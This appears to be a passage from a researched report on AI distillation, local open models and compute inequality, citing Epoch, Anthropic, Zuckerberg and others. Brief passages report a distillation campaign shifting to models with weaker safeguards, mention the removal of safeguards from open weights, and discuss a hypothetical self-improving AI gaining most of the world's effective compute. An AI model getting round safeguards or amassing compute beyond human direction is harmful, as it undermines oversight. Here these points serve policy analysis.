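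China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese firms. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

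Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. They warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has reportedly warned that the method helps companies approach the frontier but not necessarily pass it.

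People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to Realtid's summary, Chinese models are three to six months behind, and the lag could be nearly twice as long without distillation. Nobody can observe what the lag would be without distillation, but the estimate fits Epoch's view that the savings are real, though too small to remove the gap.

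### Hiding the reasoning and limiting access

The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful to a student, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide it or show customers a summary. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested students trained on commercial models' summaries and found that they still gained meaningful ability. It adds that a determined developer can select the most informative outputs and train mainly on those.

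*DistillGuard* (2026) compared several other changes to the output and found that paraphrasing the teacher's answers did little to protect it, while withholding information worked on some tasks but not others. A company can't easily refuse distillation requests either, since individually they look like any other request. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across thousands of accounts, bans those it links to a distillation campaign, and asks some customers to prove their identity.

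Realtid reports that Anthropic's measures have cut the collection of its output by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic doesn't necessarily expect the effect to last. Defences can also shift collection to less protected models. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up collecting Fable's answers about hacking and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker.

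In an April 2026 memo, White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that companies that depend on distillation may lose their abilities as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). They would more likely miss out on the next improvement, since the smaller model keeps its abilities after access to the larger one ends.

Keeping a model off the market is the most reliable defence against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If the leading companies kept their best models for themselves or selected customers, open developers could learn only from weaker ones and would probably fall further behind. But ordinary customers would also lose access to the best models, and the companies would lose sales.

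### When the teacher is an open model

Few of these defences are possible once a company has published a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can read the model's full reasoning, use its output probabilities and generate as much text as they can pay for, and the developer has no accounts to ban. A licence can still set conditions, and companies that host the model can add their own. Databricks, for example, forbids its customers to train competing systems on Kimi's output.

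Open models can also spread abilities that began in closed ones. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank, argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's gains, others can distil freely from that developer's models. American companies can do the same. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says Western developers use Chinese open models as teachers. Its example is Thinking Machines, which did the initial training of its model Inkling itself but then used synthetic data. Sequoia invests in AI companies, but Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

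Distillation may be the most useful consequence of open weights for small organisations. The smaller law firm could use K3 to write 10,000 worked examples of contract review, the number that *Stratos* used for mathematics. At 5,000 tokens each, they would cost $750, or two and a half times the firm's monthly budget of $300. The firm would also need to rent an accelerator for the training and have a lawyer check a sample of the examples. It could then run the student model on a machine in its office for little more than the cost of electricity.

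The larger firm could also distill models for every kind of work it handles. With $30,000 a month, it could try several teacher models, discard the weaker examples and pay for reinforcement learning afterwards. Distillation lets the small firm do more with its budget, but the larger firm keeps its lead.

Both firms also depend on Moonshot, or another organization with a great deal of compute, to train the teacher model. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, anyone who had kept a copy of K3 could still use it as a teacher. But they would have no newer teacher, and improving on K3 would take reinforcement learning on a scale that neither firm could afford.

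## Running open models on personal machines

The smaller law firm could run its distilled contract reviewer on a computer in the office. Which other models it could run there depends on the machine's memory and memory bandwidth.

### What each machine can hold

Phones run the smallest models. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile word game, says that language models on phones typically have under 3 billion parameters. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on local models that check their own answers, gives a limit of a few billion for both phones and laptops. That limit is based on research from 2024, and the best laptops can now hold far larger models. Apple's M4 Max chip comes with up to 128 GB of memory, which its processor and graphics cores share. That is enough for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open mixture of experts with 120 billion parameters.

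A gaming GPU has less memory but is much faster. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. At the expensive end, *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) used an Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB of shared memory to run DeepSeek V3.2, which takes up about 400 GB when compressed, and a 3-bit version of Kimi K2.5. The researchers sent one request at a time so that the models would not compete for memory. Even this machine can't hold Kimi K3, which needs 700 GB at 2 bits per weight.

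The table shows the estimated top speed for one user, calculated with the same formula as for Kimi K3. Most rows use an assumed size of 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit models.

| Machine | Bandwidth, GB per second | Model | Top speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | 60 | 3 billion parameters | 37 |
| M4 Max, 128 GB | 546 | Mixture of experts, 20 billion active | 50 |
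| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 1,792 | 40 billion parameters | 83 |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | 819 | DeepSeek V3.2, 37 billion active | 37 |

Real speeds are lower, but all four machines could in principle write faster than most people read.

### What the memory shortage has done to prices

Computer hardware usually gets cheaper with age, but gaming GPUs have recently become more expensive. Lee and colleagues note that a sufficiently powerful one cost $1,599 in 2023 and about $3,399 in 2026. They don't explain the rise, but the memory shortage probably contributed, because graphics cards and data-centre chips both use memory from the same few manufacturers. The shortage affects ordinary memory too. One Hugging Face user quoted $1,800 for a second-hand 128 GB server module. At that price, 512 GB would cost $7,200, not including a processor.

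Most households cannot afford large shared-memory machines. In an anecdotal account from February 2026, the personal blog Tao of Mac described enthusiasts on social media paying more than $20,000 for fully equipped Mac Studios, sometimes in pairs or trios. The blogger, who used an older gaming card, complained that the newest open models needed far more hardware than most people have.

Buying a gaming GPU to run open models rarely saves money over paying a host to run them. The cheapest host for GLM-5.3 charged about $1.50 per million output tokens in October, so the $3,399 price of an RTX 5090 would buy 2.3 billion output tokens. At 83 tokens a second, the card would take 315 days of continuous use to generate that many, and GLM-5.3 is better than any model that fits on it. This calculation leaves out electricity, the host's charge for input tokens, and the extra output from running several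 requests together.

The comparison is very different with the best closed models, which cost $50 per million output tokens according to *HARISSA*. At that price, the card would generate tokens worth its purchase price in under ten days of continuous use. This saves money only if the small model can do the same work.

### The lag behind the best models

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a single RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that then cost under $2,500, could run models as capable as the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier.

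Epoch worked out the largest model that each generation of card could hold, leaving room for an 8,000-token conversation and about 2 GB of software. With weights stored at 4 bits each, the limits were 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 5090. It collected scores for the best open models under those limits, fitted a straight line to their scores over time, and did the same for the best models overall. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

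| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | A mix of tests | 6.3 months |

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released in late July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight months earlier.

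The first two tests are also part of the Artificial Analysis index, so three of the four measures overlap. LM Arena is the only one that doesn't, and it gives the longest lag. But small models were catching up there, gaining about 125 points a year against 80 for the frontier.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. In its data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 52% to Claude's 77%. Tuning could explain the difference, but so could the tendency of small models to reason better than they recall facts.

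The assumption of 8,000 tokens also overstates what the gaming card can run. Reasoning models may write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and Epoch estimates that the working memory would then grow from about 6.6 GB to 15 GB. That would reduce the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. However, Epoch also understates what the card can run by excluding models that spill over into ordinary memory, an approach that works fairly well for mixtures of experts.

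### How many everyday requests a local model can answer

Many requests don't need a model near the frontier. The largest study of this, *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), gave about a million single questions to more than 20 open models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the others were reasoning problems, and 38,500 were exam questions. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, and counted a win or a tie as a success.

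The headline figure, 88.7%, is the share of questions that at least one of the local models answered correctly. Reaching it in practice would require always knowing in advance which model to ask. Testing many models also inflates the figure. MMLU-Pro, one of the exams, offers ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The actual inflation is smaller because real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes.

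Single models did less well:

| Model | Share answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 71.4% |

The last figure equals the unweighted average of gpt-oss-120B's scores on the four sets of questions, which were 88.9% on ChatGPT prompts, 64.9% on reasoning problems, and 80.4% and 51.5% on the two exams. The exams therefore count for half of the average, although they supplied less than 4% of the questions.

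The 88.9% on ChatGPT prompts is probably the most relevant number for everyday requests. It is the share of these prompts on which an AI judge found the answer at least as good as another open model's, which is a lower bar than matching the best closed model. It also covers only single questions, while real users often ask several follow-ups.

The share of questions that the best local model could answer rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Some of that growth comes from bigger machines. The 2024 model had 8 billion parameters, while the 2025 model had 120 billion and needs a computer with about 128 GB of memory.

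Cheaper machines can do well on narrow jobs. *As We May Search* (2026) gave four small models on an Apple M1 laptop five relevant passages for each question and asked for a short answer. The best model's response contained the right answer 56% of the time, within four points of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. But gpt-4o-mini is an old, inexpensive cloud model, and with only 147 scored questions, four points is about six questions.

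Small models can also fail in ways that larger ones rarely do. The developers in *Less Is More* asked for hints in a fixed data format that their game could read. A cloud model almost always gets the format right, but a phone-sized model might translate the labels into another language or stop halfway through. The developers needed a lot of extra engineering to get reliable output for a very simple task.

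### Long tasks

Agents put much greater demands on a small model, because one mistake can spoil every later step. *OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work estimating that open models lag by 6 to 12 months on personal AI tasks. Its own experiment suggests that the lag is longer for a laptop-sized model. When Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in two popular agent programs, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points.

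Part of the drop occurred because the programs' instructions and tool descriptions suit a large cloud model. Rewriting the instructions alone recovered only about 5 points. The researchers then had a frontier model read records of the local agent's failures and propose changes to its instructions, tools, software settings or weights. They kept a change only if it fixed the targeted kind of failure on held-out examples without making performance on other tasks much worse. The finished system runs entirely on the user's machine.

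The tuned local systems matched or beat the cloud models on four of eight benchmarks and came within 3.2 points of the best one on average. However, the researchers tuned each system for the kind of task on which they tested it, so a user with an unusual job would have to repeat the tuning. Tuning also needs a frontier model, so it reduces dependence on the cloud without removing it. The paper claims 800 times lower costs, but it treats local inference as free, leaving out hardware and electricity.

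So the lag of under a year probably doesn't hold for long tasks on an untuned personal machine. But the 9-billion-parameter model is smaller than the largest model that fits on a gaming GPU, so its result overstates the gap for people who own such a GPU.

*Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) describes another approach, in which a cloud model writes a program for the user's request and the user's device runs it. Where the program has to interpret private data, it sends a small local model one self-contained question at a time, and the cloud model never receives the data. For the law firm, a frontier model would plan a search through a client's files and a local model would read them.

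### What local running gives and what it can't

The strongest reason to run a model locally is privacy. *HARISSA* gives the example of clinical records, which by law cannot be freely transferred outside the European Union. A hospital can sometimes use a cloud model under a contract that covers such data, but it has to trust the supplier. A local model lets the hospital keep the records on site.

A local copy of a model keeps working if the developer withdraws it, a host goes out of business or a government blocks the service. It also works on a plane or in a village without a reliable connection. There's no usage fee, so an owner can let it sort old documents all night.

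A local user has no stronger model to turn to when the small one can't handle a question. *HARISSA* points out that the small model must then decide for itself which questions need longer reasoning. If it decides badly, it wastes time or gives a wrong answer.

Personal machines also can't run many agents at once. By Epoch's memory estimates, an RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model has room for about two conversations of 8,000 tokens. The median prompt in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed was 88,000 tokens, which wouldn't fit at all. Newer designs need less working memory, but the gap is still large, since eight B300s handled 384 such sessions with a far bigger model. A company with a cluster can therefore give each employee dozens of agents, while a person with a good gaming card can run only one or two.

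### Who maintains the software

Most people who run models at home rely on llama.cpp, a free program that loads a model's weights and does the arithmetic on almost any computer. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio use it internally. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors, without an expensive Nvidia GPU.

Lee and colleagues examined all 7,681 changes that the project accepted between then and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files involved and identified each contributor's employer from email addresses and profiles. Individuals without a known corporate tie made about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made most of the rest. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, and the code kept its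 permissive licence.

Lee and colleagues conclude that local inference lets more people run models but shifts control to hardware makers and model distributors. Their best evidence about hardware comes from llama.cpp's code for Vulkan, a shared standard that lets one program use graphics chips from different makers. Nvidia's engineers made almost no changes to this code before late 2024, but about half of the changes by 2026. One of their changes uses a feature found only on Nvidia's chips. Other makers can still add their own versions, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all chips could follow.

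Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the llama.cpp code that runs models on Nvidia chips, and the most active contributor was a researcher at a German university. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads adapted that code for their own chips with little effort. By March 2026, llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm, so local users have more choice than cloud customers.

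The case about model distributors is stronger. Every new model design needs code before llama.cpp can run it, and the developers of open models rarely write that code; their median contribution was zero. The core team did about a third of the work, and people of unknown affiliation did almost as much. Hugging Face now employs the core team, and its engineers added the tools that convert models and download them straight from its site.

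The falling share of individual contributors is weaker evidence of lost control. Their share can fall even while they contribute more, if companies add work faster. Counting changes also gives a trivial fix the same weight as a redesign. And the licence lets anyone unhappy with Hugging Face copy the project and continue it independently, though they would have to keep up with new models and devices themselves. Hugging Face can't stop people from running the models they already have, though it can influence how easily they run future ones.

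Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would put both kinds of influence under one owner. *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Hugging Face team will join Nvidia, presumably including the people who maintain llama.cpp. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use the site. Commenters replied that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own hardware.

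Huang resigned in November (Mint, *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*), so his successor will decide how to keep that promise. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report on NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. As of 4 December, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

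### Small models in countries without large data centres

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that small open models let countries partly avoid the hardware barrier because they can run on ordinary servers. He cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with compressed versions for local use, as a sign that organisations without powerful hardware can now use open models too.

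The arithmetic partly supports him. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up less than 8 GB at 4 bits. On an old two-processor server with a memory bandwidth of 300 GB a second, it could write up to about 40 tokens a second. At that speed, it could write about 1,150 answers of 1,000 tokens each in an eight-hour day, enough for two each for 500 civil servants. It would write considerably fewer if it also had to read long documents. Based on the results in *Intelligence per Watt*, a model of this size would answer about 60% of questions successfully, but the test doesn't show how well it would do in languages that were rare in its training text.

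Gomes acknowledges that running a foreign model doesn't give a country the ability to train its own, or to shape one around its language and institutions. He adds that cheap inference from foreign companies doesn't solve the problem either, because it replaces dependence on hardware with dependence on platforms. He also accepts that a government can't have the benefits of downloadable models without the risk that someone removes their safeguards. His paper is a policy argument and includes no trial of such a system in a poorer country.

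For most tasks, a ministry with a good connection would get better answers by renting a large open model from a host abroad, often for less than maintaining a server. A small local model makes more sense for records that must stay in the country, for clinics and schools with poor connections, and as a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts off service. A health ministry that can't legally send patient records abroad would have to use a mediocre model or none at all. It would need larger machines if it wanted agents to process those records in bulk.

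## Whether equal access to models gives equal power

Even if every hospital, law firm and household could use the same frontier model, through a host or on its own machines, they would still have very different amounts of compute to run it. If premise 4 is right, and power depends on how much AI people can run compared with others, equal access to models would leave power about as unequal as before. How far premise 4 is right depends on what people use AI for.

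### Needs and contests

Someone with diabetes who asks a model how to adjust her insulin before a long run needs a correct answer, and once she has it, more compute adds nothing. Her benefit is absolute, meaning it doesn't depend on having as much compute as others. She even gains from the inequality if a drug company uses its far larger budget to find a better insulin.

In a lawsuit or an election, the value of AI to one side depends on what the other side has, because only one side can win. Many uses have both absolute and relative benefits. A student with an AI tutor learns statistics however much tutoring other people get, but if she is competing for one of 200 places on a medical course, she has to learn more than the other applicants.

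Promises about AI often describe how much people will gain in absolute terms rather than relative to others. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined. Even if that happens, a large company could command a million times as much.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents may make more of life competitive. Agents can bid and negotiate against each other directly, and running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. The paper distinguishes between whether people can use agents at all, how good those agents are, and how many each person can run. Open weights help with availability and, to some extent, quality, but not with the number of agents each person can run. Sharp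 and colleagues expect compute and engineering skill to become the limiting factors once the weights are public.

In a public consultation, for example, a company running many agents could submit thousands of tailored responses, while a residents' group with the same model submits a few good ones. But the residents' group might previously have had nobody to write a response. Sharp and colleagues think agents could also help grassroots groups draft policies and manage campaigns.

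### The superintelligent lawyer

The best-known case for equal access is *The Future is for Everyone*, which Mark Zuckerberg published on Meta's website on 10 August 2026. Meta wants to build "personal superintelligence", a highly capable AI agent that each person directs towards their own goals. Zuckerberg argues that people will be safe if many of them have such agents, because they can keep each other, companies and governments in check. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as saying he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss.

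He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he says, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He reasons the same way about hacking and business.

The thought experiment compares one person having the lawyer with everyone having it. It leaves out the situation where everyone has the same lawyer but one side can afford a thousand copies, which is what open weights or a free service would produce. Those copies could read every document in the case and test each argument against every past ruling. But judges read a limited number of pages, and in many cases the facts leave little to argue about. When one excellent lawyer is enough to bring out the merits of a case, Zuckerberg is right even if compute is unequal.

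Elsewhere he relies on unequal compute to keep defenders ahead of criminals who have the same models. He adds that society must always give defenders more power and resources. But if extra compute lets the police outdo a criminal who has the same model, it should also let a bank outdo a customer.

He also writes that compute will always be finite, so people will have reason to spend it on valuable inventions instead of automating existing jobs. Meta would offer a free service and auction extra compute to anyone who wants more. His test for whether humanity keeps control of AI is whether people direct the "significant majority" of intelligence, which he says requires the companies to build enough compute. Wide access to models would not meet that test by itself.

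### A formula for contests

Economists who study lawsuits and lobbying often describe a contest between two sides with a formula like this:

share = a^r ÷ (a^r + b^r)

Here a and b are the amounts of compute that the two sides use in the contest. The share is the first side's chance of winning, or its part of a prize that the sides can divide. The exponent r sets how much an advantage in compute matters. If r is 0, compute makes no difference, and if r is 1, each side's share of the prize equals its share of the compute.

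| Compute gap | Larger side's share, r = 0.3 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | 64% | 88% | 92% |
| 10 to 1 | 67% | 91% | 95% |
| 100 to 1 | 80% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 89% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

The top row shows a gap that already exists among people with the same product. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much compute as the typical user. Some of that difference probably comes from people's choices rather than from price.

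A side with a thousandth of its opponent's compute would win about one contest in nine if r is 0.3 and one in a thousand if r is 1. So the practical importance of compute inequality depends heavily on r, which nobody seems to have measured for lawsuits, markets or elections.

If N copies of a model are worth N^r independent experts, r may well be below 1 when both sides use the same model, because copies share the same blind spots. A hundred copies are worth ten experts if r is 0.5, and a thousand copies are worth about eight if r is 0.3.

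The formula also requires the compute each side uses on that contest, not its total budget. If the larger law firm has a hundred times the smaller firm's compute budget and a hundred times as many cases, the two firms use the same amount per case on average. The larger firm still has an advantage because it can concentrate its compute on the cases that matter most and reuse work, such as by applying one analysis of a contract clause to every dispute about that clause.

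### What board games show

Games are much easier to study than lawsuits because computers can play them millions of times. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The networks learned by playing against themselves using AlphaZero, a method that searches through possible moves before choosing one. They differed in size and training time, and the boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and matched them against each other, with 1,024 games for each pairing.

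Playing strength rose by 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. In the Elo system, a lead of D points gives odds of 10^(D ÷ 400) to 1. Ten times the compute therefore gives odds of 10^1.25, or about 18 to 1, which makes r = 1.25. Jones's rougher summary is that a player with twice the compute wins about two thirds of the games, which makes r = 1.

A simple model also gives r = 1. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Jones suggests that Hex might work like this, with each player choosing from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute. On the evidence so far, though, Jones regards the match as no more than a lucky coincidence. The model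 also applies to a user who makes many independent attempts at a task and can recognise the best one.

These results are about training, but two people who download the same weights differ only in how much compute they use to run them. Jones also tested the effect of compute at inference by varying how many positions the networks searched before each move, from 1 to 512. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training could match a rival while using about a fifteenth of the search. Fifteen times as much search was therefore worth about 500 points, the same as ten times as much training, which gives r = 1.06. In Hex, extra compute at inference improved play nearly as much as extra compute in training.

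The 500-point rule holds only within a range of compute. Below that range, a network did no better than random play, and above it, the network already played perfectly, so more compute didn't help. On the 9 × 9 board, one gaming GPU reached perfect play in a little under three hours, so a rich player had no lasting advantage over a poor one with that card. But the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size. If that pattern continued to a 13 × 13 board, the same card would need about 300 days.

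Computer security may have a ceiling beyond which more compute stops helping. Zuckerberg expects AI to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and an attacker with a thousand times the defender's compute gains nothing from searching for flaws in a program that has none. In trading and politics, conditions keep changing, so it is harder to imagine a point beyond which more thinking is useless.

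Later work on other games found results of the same form. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) used networks trained on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and Checkers. It rates players so that a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Earlier research on Connect Four and Pentago had found that strength grows as a power of training compute. Together, these give the contest formula, with r equal to the exponent of that power law. In some games, the power laws held over only part of the range.

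Diminishing returns in ability, such as the "Meek Models" calculation predicts for training, don't imply a small r, because r also depends on how much a small lead in ability improves the odds of winning. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, so each further step takes ten times as much. Strength in Hex followed that rule, rising by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. The player with more compute still won nearly every game when the gap was large, because a fixed lead in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor.

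### Unequal agents in a marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a measured contest in ordinary life. In December 2025, the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about which belongings they might sell and what they might buy. Each employee received a $100 budget, and an AI agent then bought and sold on their behalf without human involvement.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Across 161 items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, differences of 12 to 13% of the $20.05 average price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as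 the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly did not notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 11 preferred Haiku's outcome. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so careful instructions did not make up for a weaker model.

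This does not give a value for r, because Anthropic varied the model and not the amount of compute. The participants were also volunteers trading with their own colleagues. A 12% loss is much smaller than the formula predicts for large gaps, but a buyer in a market can walk away from a bad offer, which someone facing a lawsuit usually can't do.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites Anthropic's experiment and three other works as early evidence that the weaker agent loses predictably. One of the three, the paper by Sharp and colleagues, is a conceptual framework and reports no experiment of its own. *The Agentic Web* also argues that agents could reduce a different inequality, the power of online platforms over their users, but leaves open which effect will be larger.

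Researchers could estimate r outside games by giving two sides of a dispute the same model but different compute budgets. Sharp and colleagues call for similar experiments, in which agents of different capability compete under controlled conditions.

### A small share of the hardware

How much AI someone can run depends on their effective compute, which is hardware capacity multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Zuckerberg warns that gains in efficiency could abruptly change the balance. He imagines a self-improving AI system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. With a fraction of the world's hardware, it could have more effective compute than everyone else combined.

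Suppose such a system has 5% of the hardware and nobody else has made any improvement:

share of effective compute = (5 × 100) ÷ (5 × 100 + 95 × 1) = 500 ÷ 595 = 84%

If an AI system with 1% of the hardware became 100 times as efficient as everyone else, it would have slightly more than half of the effective computing power. A system with 5% would have 84%, but its share would fall to 34% if everyone else became 10 times as efficient, and to 5% if they caught up completely. AI companies have often copied each other's methods within months, but a company or system that kept the discovery secret could hold its lead for longer.

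Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and others build enough compute to compete in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. By his own figure, that may not be enough. If 20% of the hardware went to self-improving systems that were 100 times as efficient, and 80% went to people, people would have less than 4% of the effective compute. The proposal works only if the companies pass the efficiency gains on to the systems people use.

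Publishing a model's weights would share some of the gains. Anyone who downloads the model also gets its design, and a model that needs fewer operations per token is cheaper for everyone to run. But improvements to training methods or serving software may not be released with the weights.

### Independence without equality

Some people defend open weights without claiming that they make everyone equally powerful. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, writes that open weights could determine whether people enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A yeoman was a small farmer, much poorer than the local lord, but he owned his land and didn't need the lord's permission to farm it. Similarly, someone with a downloaded model has far less capacity than a large company, but the company can't take the model away or change how it behaves.

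Alexander also explains why owning a model doesn't make someone a competitor in AI research. He objected to OpenAI's original plan in 2016 to share its work openly because he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier lab. Progress turned out to depend on compute and large-scale training, so people who hold the weights can use a model "but not improve upon it", which he finds less frightening.

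He doubts that open weights will last, and he thinks there are other ways to avoid serfdom, though "fewer and harder" ones. He also worries little about open models taking over, partly because he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead. If an open model turned out to be dangerous, people with the better models would have had time to prepare. Like Zuckerberg's argument about police and criminals, this argument relies on the defenders having better AI than everyone else.

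Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, two academics in Singapore, argue in an essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that free access through one company gives people less independence than a downloaded model does. They accept that Meta's plan may make individuals more capable, but argue that it may also strengthen Meta's market position and its control over the technology. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in developing countries as a matter of social and economic rights, and they argue that Facebook was the main beneficiary.

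They also question whether a company can simply hand out access. In Southeast Asia, access depends on digital skills and on chips, electricity and telecommunications, which are unevenly developed. A model trained mostly on data from other societies may also fit local languages and customs poorly. They point to SEA-LION, a family of models that Singapore developed for the region, as a better-grounded approach.

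Publishing the weights answers part of this criticism. Meta released one downloadable model alongside the essay and said it would also release a downloadable version of its more powerful Muse Spark, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*. A ministry in Jakarta can run an open model through a host independent of Meta, or train it further on Indonesian texts, but it still needs access to chips for either.

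### Selling compute by auction

If compute matters as well as access to models, one response is to spread the compute. Meta proposes free use for billions of people, plus a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want more. Zuckerberg says the auction will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. He doesn't give the rules, but an ordinary auction of this kind would work roughly as follows.

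Suppose Meta has 100 server-hours to sell one evening. A trading firm wants 70 of them and would pay up to $80 an hour. A film studio wants 30 and would pay up to $50. Fifty students each want one hour and would pay up to $10. The lowest price that brings demand down to 100 hours is just over $10. The firm and the studio pay that price, much less than they were willing to pay, and the students get nothing.

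So the auction can deliver the promised low price and still give all the extra compute to the two richest bidders. The trading firm's $80 offer reflects both how much it values the hour and how much money it has. Daly objects that if intelligence is scarce enough to auction, the wealthy get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there is nothing left to auction.

Auctions have advantages over a fixed price or a queue. The students could buy the same hours cheaply at four in the morning, when the trading firm doesn't want them. High prices also encourage companies to build more capacity. But auctions don't make the shares of compute more equal, and Meta decides how large the free tier is.

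Goodman (2026), a law professor, argues in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that the essay's main weakness is that Zuckerberg warns about concentrated control of models but leaves the companies that own the hardware to decide who gets compute. She proposes rules like those for telephone networks, requiring cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination, and a duty to disclose how much compute they control and who receives it. She also suggests that companies building data centres set aside "civic compute credits" for charities, schools and local governments, much as American cable companies had to reserve channels for public use.

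### Allowances for everyone

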